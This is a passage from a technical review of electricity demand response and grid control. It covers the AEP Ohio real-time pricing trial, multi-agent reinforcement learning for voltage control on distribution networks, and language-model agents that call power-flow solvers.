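The power company AEP Ohio ran a similar auction in 2013 on four real feeders, under a tariff that the state regulator had approved. In *AEP Ohio gridSMART Demonstration Project Real-Time Pricing Demonstration Analysis*, Widergren, Subbarao and colleagues (2014) studied 192 participating homes from June to September. Only the homes' air conditioners bid in the auction. In 96 tests, mostly lasting two or four hours, the operators set a feeder's limit below its load at the time, which drove the price to about $1,000 per megawatt-hour.

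On days without a test, the participating homes used 1.9% more electricity than a matched control group. After an adjustment, Widergren and colleagues estimated that the homes used 5.3% less electricity and had 5.0% lower wholesale costs. They made the adjustment because of how the bidding rule responds after a price spike. If the price is $1,000 for two hours and $50 for the other 22, the 24-hour average rises to $129 and the standard deviation to $263. An ordinary price of $50 the next day is then below the average. With the same settings as before, and equal room to move below the desired temperature, the thermostat's target drops from 24°C to about 23.5°C, so the house uses more power than its resident wanted. The thermostat also becomes much less sensitive to price changes. A rise from $50 to $70, which would normally raise the target by 3 degrees, now raises it by about 0.1.

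The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the headline saving an estimate of what would have happened without the tests. Only 50 days had usable data. A simulation of the same market gave smaller savings of 1.2% in energy and 2.5% in wholesale costs.

During the tests, load fell by an average of 8.6% in the first 15 minutes compared with the control group, with an uncertainty of 4.2 percentage points. In the four-hour tests on hot afternoons, the estimated reduction was 22.5%, but with an uncertainty of 23.1 points. The reduction in those tests shrank by nearly 5 points an hour. At most 5% of homes overrode their thermostats in any two-hour test, compared with up to 10% in the four-hour tests.

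Participants' bills were about 5% lower than the control group's, partly because they received incentive payments for the tests. According to *Customer Engagement in AEP gridSMART Residential Transactive System* (2014), the company also promised that nobody would pay more over the year than on the flat rate. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how households would behave if real-time prices could cost them money.

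### Selling many small responses as one plant

The operator of a virtual power plant signs up the owners of batteries, thermostats and other equipment, sells their combined response to a grid company or in a market, and then sends the equipment prices or instructions. A buyer needs to know how much power will be available and for how long. In simulations of AEP's system with 35% of homes taking part, load fell by about 5% over a 3.5-hour system peak and by nearly 8% over a two-hour peak on the feeder. These figures are optimistic because the simulated operator knew the timing of each peak in advance. After four hours most of the reduction had gone, and load rebounded when the event ended.

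Earnings from such a response vary widely between markets. Widergren and colleagues estimated the most a home could earn by standing ready as reserve in case a power station failed. It was 8 cents a month at 2013 prices in PJM, the regional market that includes Ohio, and $13.64 a month at 2008 prices in Texas.

It is also hard to pay a virtual power plant fairly for reducing demand. A meter can record what a battery delivers, but a reduction is the difference between actual use and an estimate of what use would have been. In Ohio, an adjustment to the comparison changed the estimated effect from a 1.9% increase in use to a 5.3% saving. A contract that pays for reductions therefore has to specify the estimation method in advance to limit disputes.

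### Reducing demand and moving it

Automation can also reduce a building's total demand, which may be more useful than moving it to another hour. RAND, an American research organisation, modelled both for one very cold week in Europe. When software adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings to hold temperatures more efficiently, energy reserves more than doubled and average costs fell by around 10%. Using software to move consumption to cheaper hours, for example by starting a washing machine in the evening, hardly changed prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand.

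A likely explanation is that postponed consumption still has to happen, and a very cold week has few hours with power to spare. Efficient heating lowers demand in every hour it runs. But RAND's figures come from a model of a single week, and the Olympic Peninsula homes had little heating left to postpone during a cold spell. The result depends heavily on how much demand real buildings can postpone in such weather.

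### When demand responds more strongly than supply

Prices and demand affect each other, so a price signal can create the swings it was meant to prevent. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) examines this problem. In a simple version of the problem, the price rises by s dollars for each extra megawatt of demand, and customers cut demand by k megawatts for each extra dollar. If each price reflects demand in the previous round, every round multiplies a disturbance by −sk.

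Suppose the price rises by $0.10 for each extra megawatt of demand (s = 0.1), and demand jumps by 100 megawatts for one round. The price rises by $10. If customers cut their use by 5 megawatts for each $1 increase (k = 5), they use 50 megawatts less than normal. The price then falls to $5 below normal, and they use 25 megawatts more than normal, so the swings shrink. If k is 12, the first cut is 120 megawatts, which is larger than the original jump, and the swings grow.

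| Round | k = 5 | k = 12 | k = 12, price moves halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −50 | −120 | −60 |
| 2 | 25 | 144 | 6 |
| 3 | −12.5 | −172.8 | −0.6 |

*Demand above or below its normal level, in megawatts.*

The swings die out only if sk is below 1. Since supply rises by 1/s megawatts for each extra dollar, demand has to respond less strongly to price than supply does. People who check prices by hand rarely respond strongly enough to keep the swings going. Automation raises k, because software can react to every price in every home.

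For the thermostats described earlier, k also changes from day to day, because their sensitivity depends on how much prices have varied in the last 24 hours. Hammerstrom and colleagues saw them react to smaller price movements when the market was calm, so a long quiet period could bring a grid closer to instability. After a volatile day the thermostats respond less, which damps the swings but also weakens their response to a real shortage.

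An auction avoids part of the problem because the bids show how far demand will fall at each price, so the market can account for the response before setting the price. This works only if the bids are accurate. In Ohio, installers estimated each air conditioner's power from a look-up table, and the machines generally drew more than was listed in their bids. The error did not affect the market price there, because so few homes took part that the price was always at either its base level or its cap. Widergren and colleagues warn that it could matter for stability in a large system, but neither field experiment had enough flexible load to settle the question.

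### Ways to steady the price, and their costs

Updating the price less often does not necessarily help. The multiplier is still −sk, so the swings are less frequent but grow just as much each round, and devices may respond more because they have more time. Averaging is more useful. In the last column of the table, each new price moves only halfway from the old one to the level that current demand would justify, and the disturbance almost disappears within two rounds. The system now stays stable until sk reaches 3, but the price reflects a lasting shortage more slowly. If customers barely respond, the price makes only three-quarters of the necessary rise in two rounds.

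A company can instead publish prices in advance, perhaps for the whole next day. Devices then have time to plan, and their response can't change the prices already fixed. However, these prices can't reflect a power station failure that happens after they are published, and a cheap hour known in advance can lead thousands of car chargers to switch on in the same minute.

Limits on how far the price may move cap the size of the swings but don't guarantee that the swings stop. They also hold the price down in an emergency, when the grid may need a large rise.

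With direct control, the operator orders a specific reduction instead of setting a price and guessing how customers will respond. The operator needs permission to control the equipment and must know enough about its condition to avoid giving orders the equipment can't carry out.

### Prices or instructions

Supporters of prices argue that only customers know how much a warm room or a full battery matters to them on a given day. The market can run without that information because it needs only a price and a quantity. AEP's auctions needed nothing else, although the researchers also collected indoor temperatures for their study. One price signal can reach any number of devices, and a new type of appliance can join by bidding.

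Supporters of instructions answer that a distribution network must stay within physical limits, and that customers' response to a price is uncertain. They also argue that a single price for a feeder ignores where the problem is. In the sunny feeder example, voltage is too high only at a few houses at the far end, but the price would encourage every customer to change their consumption. A separate price for each point would be more precise, but neighbours would then pay different amounts for the same electricity, and a market that small may have so few bidders that one of them can move the price.

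Real-time prices may also raise electricity costs, contrary to the usual claim that they lower them. In *Implementing Flexible Demand*, Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) simulated customers in a market for energy and a second market that corrects imbalances, and identified conditions in which real-time prices increased costs.

Both approaches raise questions of fairness. An auction gives electricity to those who bid most, and a low bid may come from a resident who can't afford a higher one. RAND raises a similar concern about automated control, which might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's overall performance. AEP's guarantee on annual bills protected households from some of the risk, but it also made the price more a signal to thermostats than a charge to customers.

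Utilities can use prices and direct control together. AEP ran two direct load control programmes as well as the auction, according to *Smart Grid Technologies Cut Emissions and Costs in Ohio*. Prices seem better suited to routine decisions about when to heat, cool or charge, where an uncertain response does little harm. Direct control works better when a cable is about to overload and the operator needs to cut demand by a definite amount.

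## Voltage control learned by many agents together

Unlike the thermostats, batteries and generators described so far, which follow rules that engineers wrote, learned controllers acquire their rules through training. Much of the research on them concerns distribution networks, where many solar inverters could regulate voltage together.

### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly reads the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

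r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward after t steps. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and three-minute steps, a reward an hour away counts for 82% of its value, and one twelve hours away for 9%. Later rewards matter most for equipment like batteries, which can't use the same energy twice.

On the sunny feeder, voltage reaches 1.06 per unit against a limit of 1.05, and one inverter can absorb 0, 0.3 or 0.6 of reactive power. The designer subtracts 1 from the reward if voltage is over the limit, and also subtracts the amount absorbed, because reactive power causes losses. The three actions then earn −1, −0.3 and −0.6. The program has no model of the cables, but after enough attempts it learns to choose 0.3. At night the best action is 0, so it has to learn different actions for different states.

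Real voltages take too many values to list, so a neural network, the actor, holds the policy. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. On average, a correct critic satisfies

Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Suppose the critic's estimate is −22, the step earns −0.3 and the critic values the next step at −20. The right-hand side is −0.3 − 19.8 = −20.1, so training moves the estimate from −22 towards −20.1. The actor then shifts towards actions that the critic scores more highly.

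To learn, the program must sometimes try actions that turn out badly, and on a live feeder customers would get the bad voltages. Hou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DistFlow Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Voltage Magnitude Regulation in Distribution Networks*, describe the usual arrangement, which is to train offline in a network simulator and then run the finished policy online.

### Many inverters, one reward

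Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, set out the multi-agent version that many later studies use. Each solar inverter is an agent. Formally, the problem is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP): several agents choose actions separately, each has only part of the information, and the next state depends only on the present state and their joint action. Its parts are:

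- a set of agents, one per inverter
- the state, which contains every load, solar output, reactive power setting and voltage on the network
- an observation for each agent, which contains those quantities for its own region, with some sensor error
- an action for each agent, which sets its reactive power
- a transition rule, which solves the power flow and then changes the loads and sunshine
- one reward that all the agents share
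- a distribution of starting states and a discount factor

The aim is to find the set of policies, one per agent, with the highest expected total reward.

Each agent chooses a number a between −c and c, which sets its inverter's reactive power to q = a√(s² − p²), where s is the inverter's rating and p is its current solar output. Wang and colleagues made each inverter 20% larger than its panels' maximum output, so even at full sun it has capacity for reactive power of up to √(1.2² − 1²) = 0.66 times that output. With c = 0.8, the agent can use up to 0.53 times the panels' maximum output.

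The shared reward is

r = −(average voltage penalty over all points) − 0.1 × (average size of the inverters' reactive power)

so an inverter can earn a better reward by helping a distant neighbour. The agents still depend on communication. The distribution company collects all the readings in a region and sends them to every inverter there.

Other designs give agents less information or different equipment. In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025), each agent runs a home battery and uses the household's own power, the battery's charge and an estimate of local voltage. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a newer benchmark, mixes four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads on a 141-point feeder, and each agent has only a small window onto nearby points. (Engineers call these points buses.)

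### Why learning together is unstable

Put two inverters at the end of the sunny feeder, and let each absorb either 0 or 0.3. The shared reward is:

| | Inverter 2 absorbs 0 | Inverter 2 absorbs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter 1 absorbs 0 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Inverter 1 absorbs 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

Early in training, inverter 2 rarely absorbs anything, so inverter 1 learns that absorbing is better. Inverter 2 learns the same thing at the same time. Once inverter 2 absorbs in more than 70% of attempts, inverter 1 does better by absorbing nothing. If both stop absorbing at the same time, voltage returns to 1.06 and absorbing becomes the better choice again.

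The results of inverter 1's actions depend on a partner whose policy keeps changing. From inverter 1's position, the feeder therefore seems to change even though it hasn't, and the inverter's stored experience goes out of date. With 38 inverters, each agent has 37 such partners.

*Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* attributes a similar difficulty to physics. The voltage at one home depends on the loads of neighboring homes as well as its own, so agents trained separately can struggle when they run together. Rare violations also make learning harder, because if moderate actions almost never cause a violation, an agent gets little information about which actions prevent one.

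### MADDPG, step by step

A common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. In the simulator, all measurements and actions are available, so the critic can score the agents' joint action, Q(s, a₁, a₂). It then learns a separate value for each of the four cells above, and the immediate reward in each cell stays the same when inverter 2's policy changes. This reduces the instability but doesn't remove it, because the value of later steps still depends on the agents' changing policies.

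The multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm (MADDPG), from 2017, works this way. Kandukuri, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep RL for Three-Phase Voltage Control and Balancing in Distribution Systems*, use it with these steps:

1. Each agent's actor μᵢ reads its observation oᵢ and gives an action. The program adds random noise so that the agents try new things.
2. The simulator solves the power flow and returns the rewards and the next observations. The program stores the whole step in memory.
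3. The program draws a random batch of 64 stored steps. For each agent it computes a target, y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′₁(o′₁), …, μ′ₙ(o′ₙ)), where Q′ and μ′ are slow-moving copies of the critic and actors.
4. It adjusts each critic to reduce (Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ) − y)².
5. It adjusts each actor's parameters along ∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇Q, which is the effect of the parameters on the action multiplied by the effect of the action on the critic's score.
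6. It moves the slow copies 1% of the way towards the current networks.

The slow copies keep the target in step 3 from jumping with every correction in step 4. Step 5 produces the coordination. If the critic predicts a better joint score when inverter 1 absorbs slightly more, given what inverter 2 is doing, inverter 1's actor shifts toward absorbing more.

After training, engineers can discard the critics and install only the actors, since each actor needs only its own observations. The actors then coordinate only through the behavior they learned in training. Suppose each inverter has learned to absorb 0.15 and inverter 2 breaks. If inverter 1 continues as before, voltage is 1.054, over the limit. Inverter 1 could respond to its own voltage reading by absorbing more, but it will probably do so reliably only if training included such failures.

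### The 2021 benchmark

Before Wang and colleagues published their benchmark in 2021, most researchers had tested learned voltage control on their own cases, which made methods hard to compare. The benchmark has three simulated networks with 33, 141 and 322 buses and 6, 22 and 38 agents respectively. The load data come from three years of records for 232 Portuguese consumers and the solar data from ten Belgian regions, both at three-minute intervals. Rated solar output is 2.5 to 4 times rated load, which makes the voltage problem severe.

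Wang and colleagues compared seven algorithms, mainly by "controllable rate", the share of time steps in which every bus stays between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit. MADDPG and the closely related MATD3 generally did well. A version with a separate critic for each agent ranked in the middle, possibly because of the instability described above. MAPPO and IPPO, which had done well in games, did poorly. Wang and colleagues suspect that these two algorithms update too cautiously to keep up with the network's fast changes.

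The shape of the voltage penalty strongly affected the results. A penalty proportional to the deviation from 1.0 gives agents the same incentive to reduce the deviation at 1.01 as at 1.06, so they waste reactive power on voltages that are already fine. A squared penalty has a weaker effect near 1.0 but can be too weak outside the limits. Wang and colleagues designed a bowl-shaped penalty that is nearly flat in the middle and steep outside. It was best only on the 141-bus network, while the proportional penalty was best on the smallest network and the squared one on the largest, so a designer has no obvious way to choose in advance.

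They also compared MADDPG with two conventional methods, optimal power flow and voltage droop. Optimal power flow uses a full network model to minimise losses centrally within the limits. With voltage droop, each inverter follows a fixed rule and absorbs more reactive power as its local voltage rises. On a difficult bus of the 33-bus network, all three methods held voltage within limits on a summer day and a winter day. MADDPG lost less power than droop but more than optimal power flow, although the droop setting may not have been the best one.

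On the 322-bus network in winter, the learned controller moved reactive power in the wrong direction, which increased both losses and voltage deviation, even though its three years of training data included winters. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents had settled on actions that worked tolerably across seasons and partners instead of learning the best joint action for each. They concluded that the method had learned something like droop control and did not clearly outperform it.

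### Why a penalty does not guarantee a limit

A policy that maximises reward will accept a voltage violation whenever avoiding it would lower the reward by more than the penalty does. On the sunny feeder, absorbing 0.1 of reactive power lowers voltage by 0.004. If the reward subtracts the reactive power absorbed plus w times the excess voltage, this absorption raises the reward only if w is above 25. The best possible policy leaves voltage at 1.06 when w = 20 and absorbs just enough to reach 1.05 when w = 30. But on a feeder where voltage responds only three-quarters as strongly, the threshold is 33, so w = 30 fails too. The designer therefore needs to know how the network responds to choose w safely, even though learning was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

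What the penalty measures also matters. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Electric Vehicle Charging Station Management in Distribution Network* (2024) points out that penalizing the number of violations can lead to a few severe ones, while penalizing their size can lead to many minor ones. Using a very large penalty weight doesn't solve the problem, because it tends to make training erratic and the trained policy is still an approximation fitted to the conditions in its training.

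Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, removed voltage from the reward and made it a constraint with a price that training adjusts. The basic update is

price ← max(0, price + η × (measured cost − allowed cost))

where the cost measures violations and η sets how fast the price moves. Start the feeder example at a price of 20, with no violation allowed and η = 100. Voltage is 0.01 over the limit, so the price rises by 1 each round. After six rounds it is 26, absorbing becomes worthwhile and the violation disappears. Nobody had to know the threshold in advance.

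Qu and colleagues train one critic to estimate future reward and another to estimate future violations. A separate network estimates violations in the current step alone, and the method uses that estimate to set the penalty for violations. When they set the penalty using the critic for future violations instead, control was good midway through training but then deteriorated, because that critic had come to underestimate violations.

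The form of the cost function also mattered. A yes-or-no cost worked on 33 buses but failed on the larger networks, where some bus was nearly always outside the limits, so the agents could not tell a bad action from a slightly better one. A stepped cost, which falls once more than 90% of buses are within limits, worked best overall.

On the benchmark's 33-bus and 141-bus networks, the method kept every voltage within limits in close to 100% of time steps. On the 322-bus network it did so in about 90%, compared with about 75% for MADDPG, and results varied widely between training runs. At 90%, at least one bus is out of range for the equivalent of 2 hours and 24 minutes a day. Qu and colleagues suggest that 100% may be infeasible on the 322-bus network. An optimal power flow on the same days could have tested this, but they compared their method only with other learned controllers.

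Even a well-chosen penalty on voltage violations limits only their average. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) distinguishes limits on expected total cost over time, limits on expected cost at each moment, and limits that must hold with certainty. A target of violations in 1% of time steps, for example, allows about 14 minutes of violations a day. It also allows 29 days without violations followed by one with seven hours of them, which might well be the hottest day of the month. In the Qu study, cost was measured on a scale from −1 to 1 with the limit at −0.5, so if the scale is linear, the constraint allowed an average cost a quarter of the way up the scale.

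The penalty weight also stops changing when training ends. After that, the actor produces an action from its inputs, and the method doesn't check the action against the limit. Checking it requires a separate safety filter.

### Networks that change shape

Distribution companies open and close switches to isolate faults and do repairs, so a policy trained on one layout may have to work on another. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *KAN-Enhanced Graph Learning for Active Voltage Control in Dynamic Power Systems*, tested a method for handling these changes on the benchmark's two smaller networks. They removed one line and added another every 50 steps (two and a half hours) on the 33-bus network and every 30 steps on the 141-bus network.

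Their critic is a graph neural network that combines information along the lines currently connecting the agents and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Its output goes to a second network with adjustable response curves, which are meant to capture the nonlinear relation between power and voltage. The rest of the method is essentially MADDPG.

| Controller | 33 buses | 141 buses | 322 buses |
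|---|---|---|---|
| *Reported by Qu and colleagues, fixed layout* | | | |
| MADDPG | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Earlier method with a safety layer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Learned price | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| *Reported by Sun and colleagues, fixed layout* | | | |
| MADDPG | 0.858 | 0.826 | – |
| Graph-based method | 0.987 | 0.836 | – |
| *Reported by Sun and colleagues, changing layout* | | | |
| MADDPG | 0.862 | 0.816 | – |
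| Graph-based method | 0.988 | 0.842 | – |

*Share of time steps with every bus within 0.95 to 1.05 per unit. The Qu figures are approximate.*

The graph-based method is clearly better than MADDPG on 33 buses, where it also cut losses by about 18%. On 141 buses the gain is small, and some voltage is still out of range for the equivalent of almost four hours a day. MADDPG's scores on the fixed 141-bus network differ between the two studies by more than the graph-based method's gain over MADDPG, so the training set-up may matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Sun and colleagues did not compare their method with the learned price or with an optimiser.

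The result is weaker evidence about new layouts than it first appears. Only the critic receives the layout, and the critic is not used once the controller is in service. Each actor reads only the voltage and power at its own bus, so it receives no direct information that a line has moved. Layouts also changed during training, so the agents had already met this kind of disturbance before the tests. MADDPG, which uses no layout information, did slightly better on 33 buses when the layout changed, which suggests that the changes did not make the task much harder.

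### Charging stations and unbalanced phases

Two papers for the 2026 meeting of the IEEE's Power & Energy Society apply learned control to other parts of the problem. In *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained agents for four car-charging stations on a simulated 33-bus network. Each agent sets the active power of its station's ten chargers, including discharge from cars to the grid. It does this using prices, solar output, the cars' needs, and voltage and load at nearby buses, which is about as much network data as a distribution company might realistically share.

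They combined MAPPO with a learned price and used a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to pick out patterns over time. In 100 test runs, the average voltage violation was 0.0042 per unit, compared with 0.0061 for ordinary MAPPO, 0.0078 for MATD3 and 0.0093 for a fourth learned method. The paper emphasizes a reduction of about 45%, which matches the comparison with MATD3. Compared with ordinary MAPPO, the next-best method, violations fell by 31% and energy costs by 5%.

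Voltage violations became smaller but did not stop. One reason may be that a single penalty covers the sum of these violations and unmet charging demand, so the controller can meet a target for the sum by charging cars more fully while voltage gets worse. Separate penalties would prevent this, though each would still limit only an average.

Distribution lines usually carry three phases, and single-phase homes load them unequally. Kandukuri and colleagues addressed this imbalance, which the 2021 benchmark leaves out. They trained three agents on 30 days of load and solar data from the Baltimore–Washington area to set reactive power every hour on a 13-bus test feeder. On ten other days, violations fell from an average of 13.2 per day to zero, and every voltage stayed between 0.999 and 1.002 per unit.

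The baseline was easy to beat on voltage because it was designed only to balance the phases, which it did perfectly. Under the learned controller, unbalance rose from 0 to 2.37% and sometimes passed the 3% threshold the paper cites. Kandukuri and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and also that such a tight voltage band reflects a simulation without measurement noise. Their agents act separately, but each one's inputs include the other agents' latest actions and the average unbalance across the network, so some system still has to collect readings from every bus and send out the result.

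Equipment also differs in speed. In *Attention-Enabled Hierarchical Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Voltage Control*, Riaz, Sajjad and Akmal (2026) use one layer to switch capacitors every hour, since frequent switching wears them out, and another to adjust inverters every 15 minutes. They report 84% to 99% fewer voltage violations than other layered learned controllers on 33-bus and 118-bus networks.

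### Against a conventional optimiser

Outperforming another learned controller is weak evidence that a utility should replace its existing methods. The few studies that include an optimiser are more informative. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Distribution System Model Predictive Control* (2026), listed among a US national energy laboratory's publications, combines a learned price with a forecast of car-charging demand on a modified 123-bus network. It appears to use one controller for the whole network, so it tests constrained learning but not cooperation between agents.

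With a lot of solar power on the network, adding the constraint to the same learning algorithm reduced the average voltage violation from 0.0011 to 0.0002 per unit, or by about 82%. Individual violations can still be much larger than this average. For example, the average would be 0.0002 if 1% of readings were 0.02 per unit outside the limits and the rest were within them.

The controller achieved similar voltage security to optimal power flow, with lower line losses. An exact optimiser minimising losses with the same limits and information would have had no higher losses than the controller, so the two methods probably had different objectives or planned over different periods. The result still shows that learned control can perform nearly as well as an optimiser on a moderately sized network.

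*Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale EV Smart Charging* (2025) compares its learned charging controller with a harder benchmark, an optimiser that knows the future. On a 33-bus network, the controller had similar typical voltages and violation rates without that knowledge. This is perhaps the most encouraging comparison, because a real optimiser would also have to rely on forecasts.

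Speed matters little at the control intervals used in these studies, although supporters of learned controllers often argue that optimisers are too slow. The 123-bus controller needs 53 milliseconds for each 15-minute interval, but an optimiser that took a minute would also finish in time. Kandukuri and colleagues report 88 milliseconds, against 182 for their baseline, in a system that acts once an hour. Speed would matter much more for a controller that responds to passing clouds from second to second, but none of these studies tests one.

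### From the simulator to the street

The other main argument for learned control is that it is "model-free". Wang, Qu and Sun and their colleagues all contrast it with optimisers that depend on an accurate network model. The trained policy contains no explicit model, but it learned from a simulator that, like an optimiser, needs data on line resistances, connections and loads. Errors in that data pass into the policy.

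Suppose voltage on the sunny feeder falls by 0.03 for each unit of reactive power absorbed, but the simulator uses 0.04. A policy that learned in the simulator to absorb 0.3 units would bring the voltage to 1.051 instead of the predicted 1.048. An engineer who finds this error in an optimiser's model can correct one number, but a learned controller generally has to be retrained.

Most of the tests above can't reveal this weakness, because researchers train and test the learned controller in the same simulator. This training gives the controller a perfect model of the test system, so the results don't show whether it can work without one. A fairer test would give both methods the same faulty model and score them on a more accurate one.

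Constrained methods have the same problem. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) notes that work on safe multi-agent learning typically assumes the network's characteristics are available, which requires active help from the distribution company. Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System*, add that most approaches neglect uncertainty in what customers will produce and consume. They account for that uncertainty in training, which should help with ordinary variation, but no training set includes every future condition. For example, if half the homes on a street buy electric cars within two years, the street's load may not resemble anything in the old records.

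Missing measurements are a more common problem. *High-Speed Voltage Control in Active Distribution Systems with Smart Inverter Coordination* (2023) criticises earlier learned controllers for assuming real-time access to power and voltage across the system. The 2021 benchmark's formal description allows for noisy readings, but these are different from lost ones. A neural network takes a fixed list of numbers as input, so other software has to fill the gap. If that software enters zero for a voltage that was always near 1 in training, the actor receives an input unlike any it was trained on, and its output could be almost anything. Repeating the last reading is safer for a few minutes. Droop needs only the inverter's own voltage, so it is a sensible fallback.

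There appears to be no published account of a team of learned agents controlling voltage on a live public network, but utilities don't publish every trial, so one may have taken place. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Realistic Distribution System Voltage Control* reports results on "a real feeder" in western Colorado with 80% solar penetration, but these probably come from a simulation of that feeder. A notice for a 2023 talk, NM EPSCoR's *Demonstrating Learning-based Volt-Var Control and Optimization in Distribution Grids*, advertises "field experiences" of AI on distribution grids but gives no site or results.

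Researchers have come closer to real-world use with single devices. *Reactive Power Control of a Converter in a Hardware-Based Environment* (2023) connects a physical converter to a simulated grid, so a learned controller can be tested on real electronics without risk to customers. *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Smart Water Heater Control* (2023) describes a real deployment, but its controller determines when to heat water and is not designed to keep a street's voltage within limits.

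## Language-model agents in grid engineering and operations

Much of a grid engineer's work starts with a question in words, such as whether a network can survive the loss of a certain line, rather than with the fixed list of measurements that a learned voltage controller turns into a setting. A power-flow solver computes the answer quickly once someone has set up the case. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, observe that preparing data, setting up cases, repeating runs and writing reports take up most of an expert's time on a study. Developers want language-model agents to do these tasks.

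### A model in a loop with a solver

A large language model only produces text, so ordinary software has to turn some of that text into actions. Suppose an engineer asks whether a network stays within limits after losing line 2–3:

1. The software sends the model the request and a description of each tool it may use.
2. The model writes a command that names a tool and its inputs, for example to take line 2–3 out of service in a computer model of the network.
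3. The software checks that the command is valid, runs the tool and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes the next command, perhaps to run a power flow and then to list any voltages outside the limits.
5. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a command, or when it reaches a set number of rounds.

Researchers call this pattern ReAct, for reasoning and acting, because the model usually writes a short piece of reasoning before each command. Nobody has to know the number of steps in advance. If the power flow shows an overload, for example, the model can then test a remedy.

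The risk of a language-model agent depends largely on the tools it can use. Running a simulation or fetching a weather forecast doesn't change the grid, but sending a control command or submitting a market bid has effects outside the computer. Rojas and colleagues recommend requiring a simulation, a rule check or a person's approval before an agent uses any tool with such effects.

### Why the solver does the arithmetic

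A power flow has to satisfy this equation for active power at every bus i, and a similar one for reactive power:

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ))

V and θ are the size and phase angle of the voltage, and G and B come from the electrical properties of the lines. Each voltage depends on its neighbours' voltages, so the solver starts with a guess and corrects all of them together until both sides match. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece by how likely it is to follow the text before it, and nothing in that process forces the two sides to match.

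Language models can get even textbook problems wrong. Rojas and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the total power of three loads. It correctly gave 900 watts of active power and 913.2 volt-amperes of apparent power (active and reactive power combined). But it gave 100 vars of reactive power, when the other two figures imply √(913.2² − 900²) = 154.7 vars. It gave the correct reactive power when the prompt included two solved examples. Both answers looked equally confident, so a reader would have had to redo the calculation to know which was correct.

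Rojas and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the data for standard test networks, with the loads and generator settings altered so that the models could not simply recall a published solution. Without a solver, the models made larger errors on larger networks. The average error in the power on each line was 2 to 5 megawatts on the 14-bus network and 54 to 99 megawatts on the 118-bus network. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on the two largest networks. When the models could call a solver, the error fell below 0.003 megawatts in every case. The same solver had produced the reference answers, so this result mainly shows that the models called the tool properly and copied out its results.

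Rojas and colleagues propose a general rule that the system should report a number only if a trusted tool computed it and it passes an explicit check. The check covers physical limits and copying errors. For example, a reported voltage might have to match the solver's value to within 0.001 per unit. If the check fails, the system should report the failure and its cause instead of an answer.

In a car-charging test over 20 days, language models without a solver left an average of 209 kilowatt-hours (GPT-4o) and 265 kilowatt-hours (Claude Sonnet 4.6) undelivered, compared with 28 for an optimiser. Agents that called the optimiser matched its results exactly but took about 30 seconds, while the optimiser alone took less than one. The extra time is worthwhile only if someone benefits from making the request in ordinary language.

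### Several models in separate roles

Some designs divide the work between several language models, or several copies of one model with different instructions. One might plan the study, another run the tools, a third check the result and a fourth write the report. In an N-1 study, a coordinating model can assign each line outage to a separate worker model and rank the results. In this literature, "multi-agent" usually means that several models share office work in this way, not that several agents control equipment.

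Grid-Agent, a 2025 system that Rojas and colleagues review, pairs a planner with a validator. The planner proposes a way to remove a voltage or loading violation, and the validator tests it on a separate copy of the network. This works because a solver recalculates the network. If the validator only reads the plan, it may share the planner's mistake, particularly if both use the same model. Rojas and colleagues make a similar point about agents that criticise their own drafts, and consider a single agent simpler and more robust unless the stages need different expertise.

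### GridDebugAgent repairs a network

Rojas and colleagues built GridDebugAgent to diagnose and repair simulated networks. It uses GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, with pandapower, an open-source power-flow program. Ordinary software first collects measurements from the case and classifies the fault by fixed rules. GPT-4o can then query the network, run simulations, change generator settings, cut load, switch lines and save a copy of the network to restore later.

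In a worked example, a user asks the agent to disconnect line 2–3 and report any problems. The agent saves a copy of the network, opens the line and runs a power flow. The voltages at two buses, 1.07 and 1.09 per unit, exceed the limit of 1.05. The agent lowers the voltage settings of two generators to 1.05 and runs the power flow again, which shows no violations. It then reports that the outage caused the high voltages and that the network is repaired.

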